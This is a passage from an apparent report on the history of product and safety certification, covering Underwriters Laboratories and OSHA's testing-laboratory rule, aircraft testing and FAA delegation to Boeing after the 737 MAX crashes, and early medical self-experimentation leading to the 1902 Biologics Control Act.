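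Visits by UL's inspectors could show that a manufacturer's own checks were failing. One manufacturer with twelve plants in the label service told UL that he did not need its inspectors because his own requirements were stricter. UL's inspectors found that some of his plants were using the wrong test methods and that none of his own inspectors was rejecting defective products. He needed three years to correct all of this. UL also took four to five thousand sprinkler heads a year from buildings after months or years of service, tested them, and told the owners which ones to replace.

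### From a private mark to a legal requirement

Buyers began to ask for UL's label. At a Brooklyn auction in early 1922, electrical dealers bid $10 a hundred for a case of receptacles after the auctioneer assured them that the goods were approved. When the buyer found that UL had not listed them, the auctioneer had to put them up again, and the best bid was $4. Insurers added to the pressure by cutting premiums for buildings with approved sprinklers. In 1921, a group of aviation insurers agreed to cover only aircraft that UL had registered (UL Research Institutes, *Safety Takes Flight*).

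These pressures did not keep every dangerous product out of homes. Wernick writes that an electric iron introduced in 1912 became very popular, although the early models often started fires. UL would not list an iron until 1926, when it tested one that controlled its own temperature.

Electrical and building codes gave the mark more force. Shortly before UL was incorporated, Merrill joined the National Fire Protection Association, a private body that writes fire-safety codes, and he later became its president. The association used UL's test results in its codes, and UL helped develop early versions of the National Electrical Code, a set of model rules for safe wiring. Under a 1914 agreement between UL, the association and the National Board, UL alone judged whether a device was technically suitable.

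Once a city or state adopts such a code, a local inspector can refuse to pass an installation, and the easiest way to satisfy him is to use equipment that a recognized laboratory has tested. UL still leaves the final decision to such officials. It "lists" a product, but only a government authority can approve or reject it, according to Robert Cook, a writer for *Security Management* quoted in a later entry in the encyclopedia that carries Wernick's history. The authority often requires a test by UL or another laboratory before approving a product.

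The federal government went further. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, drew many of its rules from the fire association's documents and the National Electrical Code, and some of those rules named the laboratories whose approval counted. Any fire extinguisher on a truck carrying explosives, for example, had to be approved by UL or by Factory Mutual, a laboratory belonging to another group of insurers. In 1973 OSHA had issued a procedure for accrediting other laboratories, but it never put the procedure into effect.

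A Baltimore rival, MET Electrical Testing Company, sued OSHA, which settled in 1983 and promised to remove the two names. In a January 1984 analysis quoted in In Compliance Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath*, OSHA conceded that it had created a testing "duopoly". The settlement called for a final rule by March 1984, but OSHA had published only a proposal by then. MET went back to court, and in December 1987 a judge gave the agency 120 days to finish the rule.

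OSHA published the rule, with its reasons, in the Federal Register on 12 April 1988 as *Safety Testing or Certification of Certain Workplace Equipment and Materials* (1988). The rule took effect on 13 June. It deleted the two names from 23 provisions and in most of them required approval by a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" instead. To be recognized, a laboratory must have the staff and equipment to test the products it covers, inspect the factories that make them, check how makers use its mark in the field, and handle complaints fairly. It must also be completely independent of the makers and sellers of the equipment and of the employers who have to use it. A laboratory can apply for recognition for a single type of product, such as safety cans for fuel.

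UL did not resist, and its representative told the hearing, "We don't want to be singled out, named." OSHA recognized UL temporarily for five years, after which UL had to apply for renewal like any other laboratory (Federal Register, 1995). By 2000, OSHA's list of notices included the Canadian Standards Association, NSF International and several smaller competitors. The programme was still running in May 2026, when OSHA added another UL testing site (PolicyRisk, *OSHA Adds One More Lab to Its Official List*, 2026).

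The 1988 rule changed who could approve equipment but did not require approval for any additional equipment. A private laboratory's decision therefore still determined whether an employer could lawfully use certain machines.

### When the manufacturer pays the tester

The insurers who paid for Merrill's first tests would lose money if he passed a bad product. In 1917 UL separated its finances from the National Board and turned to manufacturers' fees. Merrill wanted UL to be independent of what some outsiders saw as the Board's agenda. The Board also had a reason to distance itself from UL. C. F. Shallcross, one of its officials, wrote to Merrill that he wanted to keep the Board out of lawsuits and controversies like those over wire, fire hose and acetylene equipment.

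A laboratory funded by manufacturers' fees has a reason to please them. Steamboat owners had paid the inspectors under the Act of 1838, with poor results. UL charged manufacturers whether or not their products passed, so it kept the fee even when it failed a product. But it also charged for continuing factory inspections of products that passed, so it earned more by passing a product than by failing it.

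Brearley tells of a manufacturer who gave a $1,000 watch to each of four Underwriters Laboratories (UL) engineers after his device passed. They handed the watches to Merrill, who summoned the man and made him take them back. The engineers were honest, but the device had passed only after the manufacturer made changes they had suggested, so they were partly judging their own advice. Brearley says hundreds of products owed some of their success to such criticism. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in UL's own history that UL took pride in not acting as a consulting engineer for products that failed.

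Insurers kept some control after UL's funding changed. They still sat on the councils that reviewed each report, and a manager of the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired UL's board from 1921 to 1938. Their involvement was probably a better safeguard than charging for failures, because people whose companies would pay for the fires could still object to a listing.

A published standard also makes leniency harder to hide, since a competitor can buy the product and repeat the test. But the standard itself may be too lenient, and UL wrote many such standards. In 1988 OSHA found that most of the test standards in use for the equipment it was considering were national standards that UL had developed. Under its rule, OSHA generally expects the bodies that write standards to hear from industry, users, consumers and officials, so manufacturers have a say as well as outsiders.

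A laboratory can also be accredited, meaning that another body has checked its competence. OSHA encouraged accreditation but did not require it, and chose to assess each laboratory itself after inviting public comment.

Manufacturers can turn to rival laboratories to avoid a slow or overpriced tester, but also to avoid a strict one. Laboratories told OSHA that their standards and practices varied slightly, and that their internal controls kept the results within an acceptable range. OSHA accepted this and found no evidence that the differences endangered workers.

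The evidence that these safeguards work is thin. UL's failure rate of about half shows that it was willing to disappoint its clients, but the figure comes from an account of its work around 1916, before it depended on their fees. The sprinkler results are more useful because they come from 1923. By then makers had submitted hundreds of types, and only about fifteen were on the final list. Brearley also asserts, without a count, that UL's work saved thousands of lives a year. Boiler insurers could point to lower explosion rates among the boilers they inspected. The equivalent for electrical goods would be to compare fires caused by labelled and unlabelled products, but OSHA relied on testimony, much of it from laboratories and manufacturers. OSHA said it might later audit approved products to see whether they met the standards, and it dropped a proposed requirement that laboratories have provisions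 for recalling a hazardous product.

None of these safeguards would have revealed a danger that the standard didn't cover. UL acknowledges in its history that its work helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, and argues that the material saved many lives by resisting fire. Asbestos later proved deadly to people who inhaled it during mining, manufacture or removal. Merrill's 1894 report was correct about whether the paper burned or absorbed water, but he had not tested what its dust did to the lungs.

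## Aircraft: from inventors' flights to the type certificate

The first people to build flying machines tested them by flying them. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, first measured the lift of curved surfaces on a whirling arm, a rotating beam that swept them through the air. Between 1891 and 1896 he made about 2,000 glider flights. He started from low banks, moved on to higher ones, and in 1894 built an artificial hill near Berlin so that he could take off into the wind whatever its direction. He hung from the glider by his arms and steered by swinging his body. On 9 August 1896 the glider stalled (its nose rose too far for the wings to hold it up), and he could not swing it level in time. He fell about 15 metres and died the next day.

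Lilienthal tested carefully and raised the difficulty gradually. His flights proved that the gliders could fly, but he had met only upsets mild enough to correct by shifting his weight.

Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, decided after reading about Lilienthal that control was the main unsolved problem. They tried their steering method on a kite in 1899. The next year they flew a full-size glider mostly as a kite, working its controls by cords from the ground and loading it with chains in place of a pilot. Wilbur lay down on it as pilot only after these tests. Their 1901 glider lifted much less than they had calculated, so that autumn they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box about 6 feet long with a fan at one end, and compared well over a hundred small metal wings in it.

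They had calculated lift with a standard formula:

*L = k · S · V² · C*

Here *L* is the lift in pounds, *S* is the wing area in square feet, *V* is the airspeed in miles per hour, and *C* depends on the wing's shape and angle. Engineers had long used 0.005 for the constant *k*, but the Wrights' measurements indicated about 0.0033. The 1901 glider had 290 square feet of wing. At 20 miles per hour, with *C* at 0.5, the old constant gives a lift of 290 pounds and the new one gives 191. The glider and its pilot together weighed about 240 pounds, so calculations with the old constant could predict enough lift to fly when the actual lift was too small.

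The Wright brothers made between 700 and 1,000 glides in 1902 before adding an engine. On 17 December 1903 they made four powered flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds. At their father's request they did not fly together, so that one accident could not kill both.

### The Army sets a test

In 1908 the US Army agreed to buy a Wright aeroplane if it passed speed and endurance trials with a passenger on board. The Army could refuse to pay for a machine that failed, but it could not stop the Wrights from selling it to someone else.

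On 17 September 1908, at Fort Myer in Virginia, Orville Wright flew with Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, a member of the board judging the aircraft, as his passenger. A propeller split and struck a wire bracing the tail, and the aircraft dived into the ground. Selfridge died that evening, the first person killed in a powered aeroplane, and Orville was badly hurt. Orville had recently fitted longer propellers, so the trial exposed a fault that had not appeared in the brothers' own flights.

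Selfridge was one of the few Army officers who understood aeroplanes, but he had learned about them in a group led by Alexander Graham Bell that was building rival machines. Orville distrusted him because he belonged to that group. Orville completed the trials with an improved machine in 1909, and the Army bought it.

### Insurers and European governments

For years afterwards, the US government did not regulate who could build an aeroplane or carry passengers in one. By 1921 the country had an estimated 1,200 civil pilots. Insurers asked them to fill in a statement of their experience, and many exaggerated their hours or left out their accidents. The insurers therefore turned to Underwriters' Laboratories (UL).

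UL hired Rudolph Schroeder, formerly the Army's chief test pilot at Dayton, to run the work. According to UL Research Institutes, he asked each pilot for a full flying history, a medical examination and two references, and wrote to the references himself. A pilot's registration lasted a year, and UL suspended it after any crash. Registering an aircraft cost $5 and involved no test. For a separate airworthiness certificate, an engineer inspected the aircraft, completed a 17-page report, and watched the pilot fly it, staying on the ground for his own safety.

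Between 1921 and 1925 UL registered 47 pilots, about 4% of the estimated total, and 44 aircraft. It certified only 11 of the aircraft as airworthy, although Schroeder had recruited 33 inspectors around the country. Shops and city inspectors had helped enforce UL's electrical label, but a pilot who flew without insurance could ignore the aviation department. UL also could not build airports, light the routes between them or make traffic rules that everyone had to follow, and by 1923 it was becoming clear that the government would have to do these things.

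European governments had acted sooner, partly because their aircraft soon reached a border. Before 1914, a British builder could carry passengers without meeting any standard, and after a crash there was often no further action beyond an inquest, according to Wonders of World Aviation, a British magazine of the late 1930s. In October 1919, governments signed a convention in Paris on common rules for international flying. Britain put it into effect with a 1920 Act that covered certificates, factory inspections and tests.

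By the late 1930s nobody could fly an aircraft in Britain without a certificate of airworthiness, except to test it for one. The Air Ministry checked the plans of a new design before construction began, sent inspectors to the factory, and had its own pilots fly the first machine, usually at Martlesham Heath in Suffolk. Later copies needed only flights by the firm's pilot, his report and an inspector's acceptance. The maker of the Tiger Moth, a small biplane, therefore paid £60 for the first aircraft's certificate and 5 guineas (£5.25) for each copy's.

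The Ministry also acted on faults that its tests had missed. When a wooden propeller failed because it had worked loose from its hub, the Ministry grounded every aircraft with that type of engine until the owners fitted bolts with a longer thread.

### Why the industry asked for regulation

Unlike the steamboat owners, American aviation companies asked the federal government for rules. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* lists the airlines' difficulties: a sceptical public, inadequate aircraft, no liability insurance, and no system of airports and marked routes. Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs thinks this was not quite accurate, since the manufacturers distrusted one another and often could not agree on what to ask for.

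Aircraft builders had good reason to want regulation. A careful builder had no convincing way to show passengers that its aircraft were safer than a careless rival's, and each crash frightened every builder's customers. A government certificate would help passengers tell the two apart. The same law would also provide beacons and weather reports at public expense. Congress had opened airmail to private contractors in 1925, which attracted investors who wanted a stable business.

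An accident did help, though indirectly. After the Navy airship *Shenandoah* crashed in a storm in 1925, General Billy Mitchell accused the government of criminal neglect and demanded a separate air force. President Calvin Coolidge responded by appointing a board, led by the banker Dwight Morrow, that heard 99 witnesses and reported in little more than a month. Besides addressing the military dispute, the board recommended a civil aviation bureau in the Department of Commerce. Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926.

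The *Air Commerce Act of 1926* made it the Secretary of Commerce's duty "to foster air commerce", to rate aircraft for airworthiness and to investigate accidents. The department therefore promoted the industry it regulated, and might have to investigate accidents that its own decisions had helped to cause. Downs notes that the second conflict of interest eventually led to an independent investigating body. To satisfy defenders of states' rights, Congress also limited federal licensing to interstate and international flying, although everyone using the airways had to obey the traffic rules.

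### Five figure eights at 1,000 feet

William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer and wartime flying instructor who had helped write the Act, became the first head of the department's Aeronautics Branch. According to the FAA's biography *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the Branch inspected its first aircraft, a Stinson Detroiter, on 7 December 1926, before it had any regulations. MacCracken issued the regulations on 31 December.

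The regulations filled 45 pages, seven of them on airworthiness. Parks (2011), in *The first regulations*, quotes the two main flight tests, both flown with a full load. One was a half-hour flight to check stability. In the other, the pilot flew five consecutive figure eights at 1,000 feet around two pylons 1,500 feet apart, without climbing or sinking by more than 200 feet. An aeroplane that was sluggish or tended to drop in a turn would have been hard to keep within that range. Aircraft that their owners used only for pleasure needed no licence.

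A manufacturer could put every aircraft through the process separately or apply for a type certificate, which covered all aircraft of exactly the same design. *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate* describes the procedure. The manufacturer submitted, under oath, drawings, a balance diagram, descriptions of the engine and structure, and a stress analysis signed by the responsible engineer. From October 1927, the manufacturer also had to meet the engineering standards in a new handbook. An inspector then visited the factory to check that the aircraft matched the drawings. A company pilot flew it first, followed by a federal inspector. After approval, the manufacturer had to swear every three months that all the aircraft it was building matched the design, and it needed permission for any change.

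The Buhl Airster, a three-seat open biplane, received Type Certificate No. 1 on 29 March 1927. Buhl had applied 57 days earlier. John Hosch, who had graduated in engineering less than two years before, signed the certificate for the government. Buhl built only a few Airsters, so the certificate saved very little repeated testing. The Branch issued 20 more type certificates that year.

### The Grand Canyon collision and today's certificates

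Aircraft that met every design standard could still collide. On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, in airspace where crews had to watch for other traffic themselves. All 128 people on board the two aircraft died. After further collisions in 1958, Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that same year to bring air traffic under one authority. The agency also took over aircraft certification, although the Grand Canyon collision had revealed no particular fault in it.

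A new airliner now goes through four kinds of certificate.

| Certificate | What the FAA examines | What the holder may do |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | The plan for testing an aircraft that has not yet met the standards | Fly it within set limits |
| Type | The design | Use the design as the approved pattern |
| Production | The factory and its quality controls | Build copies of the design |
| Airworthiness | One finished aircraft | Put that aircraft into service |

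The experimental certificate still gives developers a period to test their own aircraft, and test pilots still take the risk that Lilienthal took, but its rules limit the danger to other people. The aircraft must stay in an assigned test area until the developer has shown that it is controllable, and it normally keeps away from densely populated places. It may not carry paying passengers, although US law allows them on uncertified private spacecraft.

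*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) includes experimental aircraft in a survey of industries that might offer lessons for AI systems that companies use internally before release. It gives more attention to pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, because their harm can spread faster and more widely than the harm from a prototype aircraft crash, and can be harder to reverse.

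### One failure in a billion flight hours

The tests of 1926 checked whether an aircraft flew well during the test. A modern designer must also show that system failures will almost never bring the aircraft down. Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which means it occurs roughly once or less per billion flight hours.

Regulators used accident records to set the limit for each possible catastrophic failure at one in a billion flight hours. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system faults caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to have no more than one accident caused by system faults per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an airliner might have about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

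No company can show this by flying. Under a rough statistical rule, *n* hours without a failure exclude, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 3/*n* per hour, so a developer would need 3 billion hours without a failure. A single aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly even one billion. Boeing's latest airliner, the 737 MAX 10, flew a little over 2,000 hours of tests, which by the same rule could exclude only failure rates above about one in 670 hours.

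Designers therefore rely on calculation and redundant parts. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. If a system has two such sensors but needs only one, and they fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the 10⁻⁹ target. But if one sensor failure in a thousand comes from something that disables both, such as ice or an error in shared software, they fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the target.

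The conclusion depends on the assumption of independence, and a test flight would probably not reveal that the assumption is wrong. It also depends on someone's judgement about whether a failure would be catastrophic or a nuisance the pilots could handle. A reviewer has to understand the system almost as well as its designer to challenge the assumption or the judgement, which is one reason the FAA uses the manufacturer's own engineers.

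### The regulator borrows the maker's engineers

Federal aviation law has allowed delegation, the use of private people to do a regulator's work, from the start. The Act of 1926 let the Secretary accept reports from qualified people "employed by the manufacturers or owners of aircraft". The FAA counts the 57 medical examiners announced on 28 February 1927 as its first designees. MacCracken's father was one of them, although MacCracken had opposed his appointment.

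The doctors who examined pilots had no stake in selling aircraft, but the regulator later also authorized engineers employed by manufacturers to approve designs. It chose these engineers individually, and they dealt with it directly. From the 1950s it also delegated some certification work to whole companies, and a 2005 rule combined and expanded those schemes. A manufacturer with an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) runs a unit whose members legally act on the FAA's behalf, though the company selects, manages and pays them.

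View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* makes the practical case for this arrangement. According to the travel blog, the FAA has about 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. The FAA could not duplicate that workforce, and the engineers who designed a new system usually know the most about it. Inspectors who no longer have to sign routine papers can also look for problems on the production line.

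The industry's safety record partly supports the case for delegation. Between February 2009 and April 2018, large US airlines had no accident that killed a passenger, and they mostly flew aircraft that manufacturers' employees had helped to certify. Delegation is therefore compatible with very safe flying, but the record can't show how much delegation itself improved or reduced safety, because better pilot training, maintenance and traffic control also contributed.

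The objection is that the unit's members feel pressure to favor the company that pays them. UL had insurers on its councils to counter that pressure, but a Boeing unit has no one in that role.

### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

The 737 MAX is an update of an airliner that first flew in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines and mounted them further forward, which made the nose more likely to rise in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used a single sensor to measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

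On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Few pilots knew that MCAS existed before the Lion Air crash, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. Boeing described it to airlines in November 2018.

Boeing's safety analysis had rated an unwanted activation in ordinary flight as "major", a category well below catastrophic. That rating assumed that pilots would recognize and correct the problem within seconds. A major failure is allowed to happen about once in 100,000 hours. The hypothetical sensor in the earlier calculation would meet that standard by itself, but it would be 10,000 times too unreliable if its failure were rated catastrophic.

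In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The U.S. House transportation committee, which investigated the crashes, reported in 2020 that at least four Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew of this test, but that none told the agency.

Boeing also expanded the software's role during development so that it worked at low speeds and could move the tail much further. In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training the MAX required. Because the group believed that MCAS operated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, it agreed to leave MCAS out of the training material. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed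 simulator time. Boeing had also learned in 2017 that the alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft, but it told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash.

The FAA made a serious mistake by letting the MAX keep flying after that crash. Its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, but the agency relied on instructions to pilots while Boeing rewrote the software.

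Weak liability explains little of this. Boeing was rich and easy to identify, and the crashes cost it billions of dollars, far more than a second sensor input and some training would have. The threat of such losses did little good because Boeing had persuaded itself that the danger was small, and its employees withheld facts from the regulator that might have corrected this mistake.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. A manufacturer must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the controls without a pilot's command, and faces penalties for hiding it. The FAA must approve each member of a manufacturer's unit, and managers may not interfere with the members' work. The agency must also check a critical new feature's underlying assumptions about pilots' behaviour before letting the company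 judge whether the feature complies. Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) mentions further requirements for documenting safety assessments.

### What the FAA handed back and what it kept

The FAA had meanwhile withdrawn Boeing's delegated power to issue airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft. FAA staff issued the certificates for every new MAX from November 2019 and for every new 787 from February 2022. The 787 had production defects such as gaps in the fuselage. This was an odd remedy for the MAX, because an airworthiness inspector checks whether an aircraft matches its approved design, and both of the aircraft that crashed had carried MCAS as the approved design specified.

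Federal inspectors did not catch every production fault either. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because Boeing's workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The aircraft was only a few months old, so the FAA, not Boeing, had issued its airworthiness certificate. In a finished aircraft, the interior trim can hide a missing bolt from an inspector.

After the blowout, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 and later agreed to 47 after extensive reviews of the production lines, according to AviationPros. The FAA also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, Fortune (2025) reported. The production limit probably gave Boeing a stronger motive to improve than the fines did, because an airliner sells for tens of millions of dollars and being allowed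 to build even one more a month is worth far more than $3.1 million.

The FAA gradually restored Boeing's power to certify new MAX and 787 aircraft. It first tried in August 2023, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found that officials had used no objective criteria and, for the 787, had relied on only three inspections, according to View from the Wing. The second attempt was more systematic. In May 2025 the agency renewed Boeing's general authorization for three years. From 29 September, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft on alternating weeks. FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. FAA (2026) reported that over eight months the two had made "comparable production quality findings". On 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the power to certify all new aircraft of both types.

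Alternating weeks between Boeing's staff and the FAA's inspectors is a sensible test for leniency. The aircraft came off the same lines, so if Boeing's staff had been ignoring defects, they should have reported fewer than the inspectors did. But the staff knew that the FAA was comparing them and that their authority depended on the result, so they may behave differently once the comparison ends. The comparison also cannot reveal a defect that both sides overlook, like the missing bolts.

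The FAA kept much more control over new designs. It approved the MAX 7 in August 2026, after almost ten years of review. According to FAA (2026), the agency "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts, the areas in which it had known too little about the original MAX.

The FAA approved the larger MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. Boeing presented the model in 2017 and once expected to deliver it in 2023. KSL's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* reports that deliveries will now begin in 2027, with 1,555 aircraft on order. Delays like this have made the pace of certification a political issue. Ryan's *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called for faster certification less than three weeks before the approval, citing foreign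 competition.

AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* describes the aircraft as the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act. But in December 2022, Congress had exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10 from a rule requiring a more modern cockpit alerting system. In return, Boeing had to provide a better check on false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence mistaken stall and overspeed warnings. Every newly certificated 737 must have these changes from October 2027. MAX aircraft already in service have until October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

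## Medicines and vaccines: from self-experiment to approval before sale

Medical researchers, like the first aviators, often tested their ideas on themselves. In *Self-Experimentation and Its Role in Medical Research*, Weisse (2012) collected 465 documented cases from the past two centuries, most of them in the United States. He counted eight deaths, or about one for every 58 experiments. Hanley (2018) notes that none occurred after 1928. According to the magazine Proto (2017), about nine in ten of the experiments gave useful or supporting results, though researchers had less reason to write up an experiment that led nowhere.

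Eight deaths is probably an undercount. Brabin and Brabin (2024), in *The relevance to medical science of doctors' self-challenge experiments with pathogens*, looked only at people who deliberately exposed themselves to infectious material. They found about 180 experiments since 1767, and the deaths they describe total 11. Nobody kept a register, and some cases are hard to classify. In 1888 a journal reported the *Death of Dr. C. K. Gregg*, a Texas physician who was recording the effects of cocaine on himself when he apparently became deranged and shot himself.

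Many of these researchers wanted to know how a disease spread, and one who stayed healthy could mislead a government. Nicolas Chervin, a French doctor, drank large amounts of a yellow fever patient's black vomit and stayed well, and his report led France to stop its quarantines in 1828. In 1835 another Frenchman, Antoine Clot, rubbed pus from a plague patient into his cut skin and was also unharmed. He became an influential opponent of plague quarantines, which England and Australia abolished in 1841. Chervin was right that contact with patients does not spread yellow fever, but Clot was lucky, since at least two other doctors had already died after similar experiments with plague.

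### Yellow fever in Cuba

In 1900 the US Army sent a commission under Walter Reed to Cuba to find out how people caught yellow fever. Carlos Finlay, a Cuban doctor, had argued for years that mosquitoes carried it. Reed said the best justification for experimenting on others was that the researchers took the same risk. James Carroll let a mosquito that had fed on patients bite him, and became severely ill. He recovered, but died seven years later of heart damage that the fever may have caused. Jesse Lazear let a mosquito finish feeding on him and died that September. Their colleague Aristides Agramonte was bitten too and stayed well. Reed never experimented on himself, possibly because the Surgeon General had told him not to.

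These bites were poor evidence, because Carroll and Lazear worked among patients and could have caught the disease another way. Reed therefore set up a camp away from the epidemic. In one hut, three men slept for twenty nights in bedding that patients had soiled, and none fell ill. A wire screen divided another hut, with infected mosquitoes on only one side. The man who lay among the mosquitoes caught yellow fever, while the men across the screen, who breathed the same air, did not.

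The men in the huts were volunteers from outside the commission. Some were American soldiers, and others were Spanish immigrants who signed a contract promising them $100 in gold and another $100 if they fell ill. The contract is one of the earliest known written consent forms for a medical experiment. In 1901 Clara Maass, an American nurse, died after volunteering to be bitten by mosquitoes in a later series of tests, and public anger ended yellow fever experiments on people in Cuba.

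### From the researcher's body to other people's

A self-test shows only how one person reacted to one sample. In 1904 Carroll and two other army doctors swallowed a typhoid vaccine that, by mistake, contained live bacteria. Carroll stayed well, but the other two caught typhoid. If Carroll had been the only subject, he might have recommended the vaccine.

Other researchers did give the public a product after testing it on themselves and surviving. Brabin and Brabin list Jaime Ferrán, who tried his cholera vaccine on himself in Spain in 1885 and then on thousands of people. Some of them died because bacteria in the vaccine were still virulent. In the mid-1930s John Kolmer and Maurice Brodie each took his own polio vaccine without serious harm, but both vaccines later gave some children polio.

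Drug company scientists also experimented on themselves. Susan Hurley, in the journal *Hektoen International*, describes a group of pharmacologists at the Danish firm Medicinalco who routinely tried new drugs on themselves in the 1940s and called themselves the "Death Battalion". The firm gave them a glass of port for each blood sample. It discovered that disulfiram, a drug it was testing, makes people unable to tolerate alcohol when one of the scientists felt ill after his lunchtime beer.

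Self-testing had critics even when it was fashionable. An 1886 editorial, *No Right to Trifle with Human Life*, called the doctor who takes an unknown drug "a fool, albeit a noble one" and recommended testing on animals instead. Doctors more commonly tried new drugs on other people than on themselves, according to *Remedies*, an 1887 editorial.

Those people were often in no position to refuse. The nineteenth-century lecture *Value of Experiment in Preventive Medicine* reported that some criminals had escaped punishment, even execution, by agreeing to dangerous experiments. Doctors at a Yorkshire asylum published 80 papers in the 1870s, 18 of them on trials of the dispensary's drugs on patients and animals, according to *The West Riding Lunatic Asylum Medical Reports*, a modern history. During the Second World War, American researchers infected prisoners at Stateville in Illinois with malaria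 to test treatments. Hilary Koprowski swallowed his live polio vaccine in 1948, and in 1950 fed it to 20 children at a New York institution for people with mental disabilities. The children had not chosen to take part, though none became ill.

The worst abuses happened in German concentration camps. At Dachau, doctors gave 40 to 60 Roma and Sinti prisoners seawater treated in various ways, until they had convulsions and some sucked washing water out of cleaning rags. *Erwin Deutsch, the Eppinger Clinic and the legacy of the Second Vienna School of Medicine* reports that a former prisoner recognized the Austrian doctor responsible, Wilhelm Beiglböck, in a British detention camp. An American court tried him with other doctors at Nuremberg. Its 1947 judgment set out ten principles, now called the Nuremberg Code, the first of which requires the subject's voluntary consent. The Code also forbids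 experiments that researchers expect to kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps", where the researchers are subjects too. With this exception, the judges kept some of Reed's idea that sharing a risk helps to justify it.

American researchers largely ignored the Code. In 1966 Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, described 22 studies by respectable colleagues that had endangered patients, often without their knowledge. In one, researchers had deliberately infected children with hepatitis at Willowbrook, a state institution in New York. According to Lederer's *Dying for Science* (2015), Beecher's seven-page article inflamed public and professional debate. In 1972 the press revealed that government doctors had spent forty years observing untreated syphilis in about 400 Black men at Tuskegee, Alabama. Congress responded in 1974 by requiring a review board to examine federally funded research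 on people before it starts.

Self-testing can still give a researcher false moral confidence. In 1986 the French immunologist Daniel Zagury injected himself with an experimental AIDS vaccine because he thought it wrong to try it on anyone else first. According to the Daily Herald, he soon gave it to a small group of children in Zaire. His consent to the risk could not replace theirs. In *Self-censorship*, Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) report that some review boards refuse all self-experiments while others consider them outside their responsibility. They argue that both responses are mistaken.

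Consent rules protect people who know they are in an experiment. Someone who bought a new medicine at a pharmacy in 1900 was in much the same position as a research subject, but nobody had told him so and nobody was recording what happened to him.

### The horse that had tetanus

The first American law to require a federal licence for medicines followed a mistake by the city government of St. Louis. Diphtheria is a throat infection whose toxin killed many children. To make the antidote, health departments injected horses with the toxin, waited for them to produce antibodies, and bottled the clear part of their blood. St. Louis used a retired milk-wagon horse named Jim, who supplied more than 30 quarts.

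The city's bacteriologist took blood from the horse Jim on 30 September 1901. Two days later Jim fell ill with tetanus and the staff killed him. According to US Deadly Events' *1901 — Oct 19-Nov 7, Tetanus tainted (horse blood) diphtheria antitoxin*, the staff had orders to destroy the September serum. Some of it went out anyway, partly in bottles dated August. AAI's *Hero Horses in the Fight Against Disease* describes how Dr. R. C. Harris gave it to a girl with diphtheria and, as a precaution, to her younger sister and brother. All three died of tetanus. Harris reported the deaths and learned of other children who had fallen ill after the same treatment. Thirteen children died in all. Injecting the serum into a laboratory animal would probably have revealed the poison, but nobody did this before releasing it.

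Nine children in New Jersey died soon afterwards from contaminated smallpox vaccine, according to Junod (2002), in *Biologics Centennial*. Frightened parents across the country refused the antitoxin, and Chicago's diphtheria death rate rose by a third, according to Wellcome Collection, a museum and library in London.

The Biologics Control Act (U.S. Congress, 1902) forbade anyone to sell a vaccine, serum or antitoxin across state lines unless it came from an establishment with a federal licence. Each package had to carry the maker's name, address and licence number, and a date after which the contents might no longer work. Inspectors could enter the premises at any reasonable hour. A violation could bring a $500 fine, a year in prison, or both.

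The licence covered the factory rather than the product, so officials could refuse one to a dirty laboratory but not to a clean one that made something useless. Coleman (2017), in *Early Developments in the Regulation of Biologics*, finds that the Public Health Service therefore read the Act narrowly, so that fewer worthless drugs would carry the prestige of a government licence. The Act also didn't cover the kind of case that had prompted it, a city making serum for its own residents, because this was not trade between states.

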